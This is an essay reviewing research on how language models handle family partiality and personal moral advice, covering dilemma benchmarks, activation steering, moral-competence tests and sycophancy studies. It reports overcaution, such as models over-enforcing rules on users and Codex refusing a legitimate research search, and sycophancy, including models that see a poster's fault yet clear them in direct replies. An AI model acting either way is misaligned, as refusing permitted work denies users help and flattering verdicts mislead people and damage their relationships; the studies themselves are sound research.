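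The forced-choice format is another limitation because, as in *Utility Engineering*, a model could not say that the answer depended on something else or suggest negotiating with the gang. Sauter and Schirmer also switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it. When they switched it back on for two models, the relational shift fell from 0.047 to 0.033 in GPT-5.1 and from 0.061 to 0.051 in Qwen3-8B, so reasoning probably wasn't the main thing missing. They collected the answers in November 2025, and developers have since released newer models.

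### Turning partiality up and down

Sauter and Schirmer then tried to control the shift from inside a model. They used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. The method, known as activation steering, has three steps:

1. Record the activations at the end of the base question and at the end of the relational version, and subtract the first from the second. The remainder should reflect the relationship, since the rest of the dilemma is the same.
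2. Average these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to those in which the relationship pushed the model further towards breaking the rule. The result is a steering vector, s.
3. While the model reads a new dilemma, replace the activations h in one layer with h + αs, rescaled to their original overall size. A positive α should strengthen the effect of the relationship, and a negative α should weaken it.

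They tested steering on 32 dilemmas they had not used in the second step. Each unit of α raised the relational shift by about 0.017. According to the fitted line, the shift was about 0.06 without steering, 0.14 at α = 5 and slightly below zero at α = −5. Steering reduced the model's scores on general tests by one to three percentage points. Written instructions, such as telling the model to be strictly impartial or reminding it that people owe more to those close to them, changed the relational shift less than steering did.

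The number α is similar to the weight w that the mother put on her daughter's interests, except that an engineer chooses it. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need a low α and a personal assistant a higher one. This fits the revised version of Symons and Sanwoolu's argument, in which a chatbot's weights are not its own, though that matters less for an adviser than for a party to the dilemma.

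It's also unclear whether the vector captures partiality or a readiness to break rules. The second step favours dilemmas in which the model moved towards breaking the rule, and adding the vector to dilemmas about strangers also made the model break rules more often. In all the relational versions, helping the person close to you means breaking the rule, so both explanations predict the same results. Dilemmas in which favouring your family means keeping a rule could distinguish them. For example, a man might have promised to drive his sister to hospital and then meet a stranger who also needs a lift. A partiality vector should make the model choose to keep the promise, while a rule-breaking vector should make it choose to break the promise and help the stranger.

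In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models and found separate directions in their activations for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Pushing the activations along one of these directions changed the model's judgements about the matching kind of case. The directions were already distinct in models that had only learned to predict text, though later training altered them somewhat. This supports the earlier suggestion that predicting text encourages a model to learn several ways of evaluating things. However, a model that represents loyalty and fairness separately could still combine them into one score when it answers.

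### Shifts caused by irrelevant details

A change in a model's answer shows that it responded to the change in the text, but not necessarily to the relationship. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short, unrelated stories before moral dilemmas, including those in MoralChoice. The stories were pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (such as getting ready for work) or unpleasant (such as a bad smell). They introduced the dilemma with the word "Later" to make it even clearer that the story was unrelated.

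Unpleasant stories generally made models more likely to break moral rules. The largest effect came in dilemmas with an obvious right answer, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In these dilemmas, unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a very small model, more than 30 percentage points less likely on average to follow the rule. Any story made this model worse, so much of the effect came from the extra text rather than its unpleasantness. GPT-4.1, the largest of the four models in the main tests, was less affected. Its answers to the ambiguous dilemmas with unpleasant stories didn't differ reliably from its answers with no story.

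If adding a story about a bad smell can shift a small model's answers by 30 points, a relational shift of 5 or 10 points is weak evidence that the model understands families. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they didn't test morally irrelevant changes. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because they averaged over wordings and orders, and their relational versions changed only a few words rather than adding a whole story. The shifts were also consistent in direction, which suggests more than random instability. Still, it would have been useful to test a morally irrelevant change, such as describing the hostages as "a group of accountants".

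### Why matching verdicts is not enough

Even a model that changed its verdicts exactly when people did might not be reasoning well. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar reviewed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer, such as a majority vote or an expert's opinion. Only 33 prompted models to justify their answers.

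One objection from Snoswell and colleagues is that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there may be no single correct answer for a model to match. A partialist and an impartialist, for example, may both be reasonable and still disagree about how much a man should give up for his brother. If so, scoring a model against the majority measures how conventional its verdicts are. Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable and consistent with one another, but only 10 of the papers assessed reasonableness and only 28 assessed consistency.

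Another objection is that predicting people's answers is a different skill from reasoning. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, draw an analogy with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted what people say about arithmetic would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. Similarly, a model that perfectly predicted what people say about family obligations would repeat their prejudices about what daughters owe.

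Test designers also pick out many of the relevant facts for the model. When a two-sentence dilemma includes the words "your family", the model hardly has to work out that the relationship matters. People who ask for advice often mention the important fact only in passing during a long account of a family argument, or leave it out. According to Snoswell and colleagues, only one of the 69 papers required models to pick out morally relevant facts from unfiltered information, and only three tested whether models could tell when they needed to know more. Contextual MoralChoice appeared after the review but has the same limitation.

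### Finding what matters

Kilov and colleagues designed a test to fill some of these gaps. For each story, they asked models and people to do five things:

- identify the morally relevant features
- give each feature a weight, with the weights adding up to 100
- explain why each feature matters
- reach an overall judgement
- say what further information would help

If the story were Peter's, a respondent might give 50 points to his father's wishes, 30 to the children's needs and 20 to the cost of the home. Asking for weights that add up to 100 puts every consideration on a single scale, which is what Symons and Sanwoolu object to in AI. But respondents are also asked to explain why each feature matters, so they can say that a promise and a bill matter in different ways.

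The first experiment used 12 stories from published collections. Six models answered, among them GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and so did 22 members of the public. Another 590 people then compared answers in pairs and chose the better one on each of the five tasks. To turn these choices into scores, Kilov and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that assessors prefer answer i to answer j is

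P(i over j) = e^(βᵢ) / (e^(βᵢ) + e^(βⱼ)).

The public's answers have a score of 0. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for identifying the relevant features, which means assessors would prefer its answer to the public's about 58% of the time. Four of the six models beat the public on this task, and no model did significantly worse than the public on any task.

For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues used 12 unpublished stories, which the models couldn't have seen in training. GPT-4o rewrote them to remove morally loaded words that would hint at the answer. The researchers also recruited professional moral philosophers to answer. This time three models did significantly worse than the public at identifying the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 in the first experiment to −0.35, so assessors would prefer its answer only about 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5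 Flash were also significantly worse at weighting the features. No model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

Kilov and colleagues infer that ordinary tests overestimate models because the questions highlight what matters. If they are right, the models resemble Oliver, who could argue well about Peter's father once somebody mentioned him but might not have thought to ask about him. That would be a serious weakness in an adviser on family matters, because people who ask for advice about their relatives often give only their own side.

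The results could have other explanations. The second experiment used different stories, respondents and assessors, and its assessors lived mostly in Britain, whereas most of those in the first lived in North America. A cleaner test would use the same stories with and without the loaded words. GPT-4o, which rewrote the new stories, was also one of the three models that didn't fall behind, and stories in its own style may have been easier for it. Some models also didn't get worse at everything. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash beat the public at identifying what other information it needed.

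It is also unclear how well the assessors could judge moral reasoning. They rated the philosophers no higher than the public on any of the five tasks. This may be because philosophers are no better than other people at everyday dilemmas, or because the assessors, who were members of the public themselves, can't recognise better moral reasoning. If the second explanation is true, the scores partly measure how persuasive an answer sounds. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style between models and people may have influenced the assessors. The scores still measure how good the reasons look to ordinary readers, which is more than a verdict alone can show.

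The people's answers also had an advantage in the first experiment. Four to six members of the public answered each story, and the researchers kept only the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. A model that lost to the best human answer might still have done better than most of the people.

### Newer models

Seth Lazar, who worked on both the review and the experiments, now takes a more favourable view of what models can do. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, he writes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human. He recommends giving the best available models, with reasoning switched on, a personal dilemma or a favourite philosophical case, and predicts that their answers will nearly always be more sensible than most people's. He adds that models often have to decide which risky requests to answer, and he thinks they do this well.

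This doesn't contradict the earlier experiments, which used much older models and better-than-median human answers. But a conversation about a favourite case is a weaker test than a controlled comparison. A philosopher who types in a dilemma has usually already chosen and included the facts that matter, which gives the model the help that Kilov and colleagues tried to remove. A user may also be impressed by an answer partly because it agrees with him, and studies of sycophancy suggest that models often agree with their users.

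Lazar distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from behavioural competence, the disposition to act on them. Someone can have either without the other, like a moral philosopher who neglects his children or a kind neighbour who can't explain why she helps. Lazar says his group has mostly studied analytical competence, which is also what an adviser most needs. A companion such as Parentbot would also need behavioural competence, which an excellent answer about what parents owe wouldn't demonstrate.

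He also describes a fault that could affect advice about families. He and his colleagues argue that training models to obey their own rules makes them too eager to enforce rules on their users, even absurd or unjust ones. For one paper, he wanted to find people who had asked on internet forums how to get around such rules. OpenAI's Codex refused to help with the search, while Claude explained its reluctance and agreed to help once he had answered its concerns. If a woman asks how to see her father outside a hospital's visiting hours, a model that treats those hours as final might overlook her strongest reason for an exception, which is that he is dying. Sauter and Schirmer's results suggest something similar, since newer models mostly followed the rules in the base dilemmas more strictly, and direct orders had almost no effect on the models tested.

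Researchers could combine the two main designs by hiding the fact that the girl is the server's daughter in a page of details about school meals, then making her someone else's child or changing whether the food came from home or the canteen. They could also ask the model what else it needed to know. A model would fail if it missed the relationship until somebody pointed it out, or if it noticed the relationship and gave the daughter extra canteen food, even if its verdict on the original lunch case matched everyone else's.

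## Whose side deployed assistants take, and what people expect of them

Suppose Elena tells a chatbot that she spent three weekends clearing out her mother's flat while her sister Clara stayed at home, and asks which of them is in the wrong. Elena doesn't know that Clara has paid their mother's rent for two years, so she doesn't mention it. In most experiments, the researchers choose every fact in the dilemma, but here the assistant has only one sister's incomplete account.

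An account like Elena's is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who are in the wrong also tell stories in which they look reasonable. Suppose that 95% of people who are in the right sound blameless when they describe a quarrel, and that 80% of people who are in the wrong do too. If an adviser starts out thinking there is an even chance that Elena is in the wrong, her blameless-sounding story should change that probability to

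(0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.46.

The percentages are invented, but as long as they are close together, the adviser should end up almost as unsure as before.

A colleague who hears the story over lunch has the same problem, but an old friend may have met Clara, or may remember that Elena tends to keep track of who does more. An assistant can learn some of what a friend would know by asking questions, such as whether Clara helps their mother in other ways. Elena can't report what she doesn't know, but the question might prompt her to ring Clara and find out. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) suggest such follow-up questions in *ELEPHANT*, but add that current models are poor at asking them and that asking every time would make conversations worse.

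Memory also helps somewhat. An assistant that keeps notes between conversations might find that in March Elena complained about Clara "showing off with money" to their mother, and ask what she meant. But the notes contain only Elena's account, however often she complains about Clara. An assistant that also talked to Clara would know more, but it could hardly use what she said without betraying her confidence.

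### How often assistants side with the user

Even with all the facts, an assistant might side with Elena because she is the one asking. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much "sycophancy". *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 11 models using the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers asked each model to judge 2,000 posts in which the vote had gone against the poster. On average, the models cleared the poster in 51% of cases.

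Missing information can't explain this result. The Reddit users had also read only the poster's side, and they still found fault with it.

The contrast with people is less stark than it looks, however, because the researchers selected only posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong. That selection set the human rate of clearing the poster at 0%, although some individual readers would surely have disagreed with the verdict. Cheng and colleagues report that the result holds against other baselines, such as the judgements of online crowdworkers. They also tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice. Human advisers had endorsed the person's action in 39% of their replies, and the models did so much more often. But this comparison excludes replies that took no explicit position, leaving only 885 for a typical model.

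A model that clears most posters might simply have lower standards than Reddit. To test this, Cheng and colleagues built *ELEPHANT* partly from 1,591 posts in which readers had cleared the poster, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the other person's point of view. In one original, somebody refuses to help their mother after she says "you know nothing". In the rewritten post, the parent asks whether it was wrong to call her daughter young and stupid during an argument about birth control. Gemini cleared the daughter and blamed the parent, while GPT-4o cleared them both. A model's score is

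number of pairs in which it clears both narrators / number of pairs.

The average was 48%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 15%, GPT-5 22%, GPT-4o 40%, and one of Meta's Llama models 68%.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean a model is siding with the user. A model that tossed a coin for every post would score 25%, and one that cleared seven narrators in ten at random would score 49%. "Asshole" is also a harsh word, and a lenient judge might sincerely think neither the mother nor the daughter deserved it. The models had only two verdicts to choose from, so they couldn't answer that both had behaved a little badly.

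In *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, a five-week course project, Alexis Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewritten post left out what the mother did wrong, it was reasonable for a model to clear her. Using only the faithful versions lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, though it remained substantial.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) avoids the rewriting problem by keeping the conflict the same and changing the model's task. Seven models judged Reddit posters independently and also replied to them directly. In the direct replies, GPT-5's verdict shifted from "at fault" to "not at fault" at a rate of 40.6%, and a Llama model's did so at 46.3%. So these models could often identify what the poster had done wrong but left it out of their replies. This is the strongest evidence that addressing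 the user changes the verdict, since lower standards would have affected both tasks.

### What approval does to the quarrel

Elena and Clara will still be sisters after the conversation, so what Elena does next matters. Cheng and colleagues asked 1,605 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what the poster had done. Another 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both groups then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising or changing their own behaviour. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were, on a seven-point scale, when the reply was approving.

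| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with varied tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with replies labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Some participants also wrote a message to the other person in the conflict. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

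None of the experiments had a neutral group, so the differences combine the effect of approval with that of disapproval. This matters most for the live chats, which were about real conflicts where nobody had established who was right. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed one chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. If Elena had done nothing wrong, the disapproving chatbot might have persuaded her to apologise anyway, and that would have counted as a good result. The live chats show that a chatbot's opinion influences what people intend to do about a quarrel. The imagined conflicts are better evidence that approval misleads people, because Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault.

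The approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. This may be the most serious fault in an adviser on personal obligation, because a reply that hardly mentions Clara doesn't help Elena work out what she owes Clara.

Telling participants that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on them. The effect was larger among people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often used words like "fair" and "honest" for a chatbot that had merely agreed with them. They also rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and said they were more likely to come back for advice. A company that trains its assistant to please users therefore has a commercial reason to let it keep approving of what they do.

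### Where the habit comes from

If people prefer approval, training AI systems on their preferences should teach the systems to give it. *ELEPHANT* offers modest support for this. In three collections of advice that developers can use for such training, 38% of the preferred replies validated the user's feelings, compared with 33% of the rejected ones.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures how often two small open models, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, validated Reddit posters who were at fault. SmolLM3 did so in 14.4% of its replies when it had only learned to predict text, in 62.0% after training on sample conversations, and in 52.7% once training was complete. OLMo 3 went from 19.6% to 73.9% after the sample conversations. The starting figures are rough, because the researchers could keep only 32% and 15% of the models' earliest replies. Still, these two models seem to have picked up most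 of the habit by imitating examples of a helpful assistant, before any training on preferences between answers.

The habit comes from how developers train models, and it varies a good deal between them. It is hard to remove. When Cheng and colleagues told models to validate users less "when it is appropriate to do so", the models tended to apply the instruction to nearly everything or nearly nothing. Rewriting the posts in the third person reduced the share of conflicts in which GPT-4o cleared both sides only from 40% to 35%. Training a small model to value responsibility worked better, cutting its rate to 23%. Reasoning may also help. Alexis Wang measured a rate of 49% for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, against 66% for the company's V3.

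Evidence about newer models is thin. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash for romantic advice and followed each reply with a question such as "Are you sure?" Both models became more likely to affirm the user's position, though the increase was much smaller for Gemini. But replies were limited to 100 tokens, and many of the prompts described a worry, such as jealousy, rather than anything the user had done wrong. Anthropic's own audit, reported in *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), gives Claude Opus 5.5 an average sycophancy score of 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly better than Opus 5 at 1.77. The audit covers excessive praise, agreement and apology in general, so a model could do well on it and still tell both Elena and Clara that they were right.

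### Loyalty or flattery

An assistant that takes Elena's side looks partial to her. Some philosophers would say that a good friend should favor her. Sarah Stroud, for example, has argued that friendship requires giving friends more benefit of the doubt than the evidence supports. It would not be odd for Elena's best friend to believe Elena and Clara's best friend to believe Clara.

This is a difficulty for the paired posts in *ELEPHANT*, because Cheng and colleagues treat clearing both narrators as a sign that a model has no consistent moral view. Between them, the two best friends also clear both sisters. One could argue that each conversation with an assistant is like a separate friend, much as each copy of Parentbot was supposed to have its own favourite child.

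The claim fails because partiality depends on a relationship, and the assistant had none with Elena before she typed her question. If Clara had borrowed Elena's phone and told her own version, the assistant would have sided with Clara, while Elena's best friend would have noticed that someone else was writing.

One could answer that some special obligations work this way. A lawyer acts for whoever hires her and could have represented the other side. But a good lawyer tells her client in private when the case is weak, even if she then argues it in court as well as she can. Concern for a client or a friend shows in what one does for them, and is compatible with telling them they are wrong. If Elena is about to lose her sister over a misunderstanding, a loyal friend would help her to apologise. An assistant that tells her she has nothing to apologise for approves of her as a friend might, but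 without the concern for her that makes a friend's approval valuable.

Cheng and colleagues also note that an assistant lacks some of the social pressures that discourage a friend from taking sides too readily. A friend who advises Elena may have to face Clara at a birthday party, and may worry about what happens to the whole family. An assistant never meets Clara, and has no information about any damage unless Elena mentions it.

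### What developers want the assistant to owe

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on whom their assistants should serve. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude acts on behalf of three "principals": Anthropic, operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) and users. Operators may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against them. Claude should consider other people's interests but not represent them. In a negotiation, for instance, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side but shouldn't argue for that side's interests. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules rank above developers' instructions, which rank above users' instructions. Both companies say their assistants should not be sycophantic.

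The duty to serve one's own user has the form of an agent-relative reason. In the earlier notation, if A will help p's user, then p has reason to do A. A copy of Claude talking to Elena has this reason to help her, while a copy helping somebody else with a tax return does not. The duty not to deceive Clara is different, because Claude owes it to everyone. So the documents combine a special obligation with natural duties, roughly as a lawyer's professional rules do.

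Having the right form doesn't show that the assistant owes anything. If Symons and Sanwoolu are right, no AI can hold a special obligation, but Anthropic and OpenAI can still have duties to their customers. On that reading, the documents describe how each company intends to use software to meet its own duties. Elena would get the same help on either reading, but on this one, if the help went badly, she would have a complaint against the company, not Claude.

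An assistant that follows these documents should care more about helping Elena than about helping Clara, who isn't its user. But when it advises Elena about Clara, it should not conclude from this that Elena is more likely to be right. The sycophancy studies suggest that models tend to favor the user's beliefs as well as the user's interests.

Anthropic's researchers also studied which values Claude expresses in practice, analysing about 300,000 conversations from February 2025 that involved matters of opinion or judgement (*Values in the Wild*, 2025). When users asked for relationship advice, Claude was especially likely to express "healthy boundaries" and "mutual respect". Across all these conversations, it strongly supported the user's values in about 28% and strongly resisted them in 3%. These figures don't show how often Claude was right, since most users' values are presumably fine.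 Advice about "healthy boundaries" can also easily go wrong when Claude hears only one side. For example, it would be good advice if Clara were exploiting Elena, but not if Clara were quietly paying the rent.

### What people expect from an artificial adviser

What counts as letting someone down depends partly on the role one has in their life, and people may not expect the same of an AI in a role as they would of a human being. Psychologists have measured such expectations between people. Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues (2025), in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms*, describe a survey in which a representative sample of Americans rated relationships on four functions:

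- care, meaning help that doesn't depend on getting something back
- transaction, or keeping track of who has given what
- hierarchy
- mating

People thought that siblings should care for each other a great deal, with little keeping track of favors, little hierarchy and no sex. By this standard, Elena's resentment about the three weekends departs from how sisters should behave, because she is keeping count. The ratings were better than genetic relatedness or social closeness at predicting how wrong other participants would find particular acts in each relationship. For example, people judged it worse to neglect someone's emotional needs in relationships where they expected more care.

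Reinecke and colleagues propose asking the same questions about AI systems that act as assistants, teachers, colleagues, friends or romantic companions. They leave out parents and siblings because they find it hard to imagine AI in those roles, at least for now. They also expect some norms to transfer badly. Friendship involves mutual care, but they assume that AI systems have no needs, so a user would have nothing to give back. Their paper is a research plan and doesn't yet show whether people want an AI friend to take their side.

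Simon Myers and Jim Everett studied expectations of moral advice in four experiments, published in 2025, with 2,604 participants in total. People trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. They also distrusted advisers of either kind who gave utilitarian advice, which aims at the greatest total good, and they expected artificial advisers to be more utilitarian. Even when participants agreed with an AI's advice, they expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a person.

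The machine these participants imagined would probably tell Elena to do whatever was best for everyone, and count Clara's happiness equally with Elena's. Assistants have tended to err the other way, by telling users what they want to hear. Most of the models in the Greatest Good Benchmark didn't fit the expectation very well either, since they rejected harming some people to help a larger number.

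The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an "artificial moral advisor", based on Firth's ideal observer, that would favour nobody unless its user told it to. Elena could enter her own principles, for instance that family comes before money, and the system would show her what followed from them, within some basic limits such as a ban on stealing. Like the aunt in the lunch case, it would be judging someone else's obligation.

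Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that people don't have a fixed set of principles to enter. What people value changes with experience and with the framing of a question. If Elena set up the adviser in January, when she was angry with Clara, it might still apply the same principles in June. An assistant that remembers past conversations could have the same problem if it treats something Elena said in anger as a lasting fact about her. A friend can make this mistake too, but she is more likely to have noticed that the sisters are speaking again.

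These surveys and criticisms are useful to designers. If people already think of AI as objective, for instance, an assistant that sides with its user may do more harm than a friend who everyone knows is biased. Expectations can also create duties for companies. A firm that sells a chatbot as a loyal friend encourages people to rely on it, and the firm owes them something if it suddenly changes the product.

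But people's expectations don't show what a system can do. Myers and Everett's participants could be wrong about how AI reasons, just as users were wrong to call a chatbot fair when it had only agreed with them. People's expectations will also change as they use assistants more. Even if a survey found that nearly everyone expects an assistant to be neutral between sisters, someone would still have to test whether it is by giving it Clara's version as well, with the rent and the three weekends in both accounts, and comparing its answers to the two sisters.
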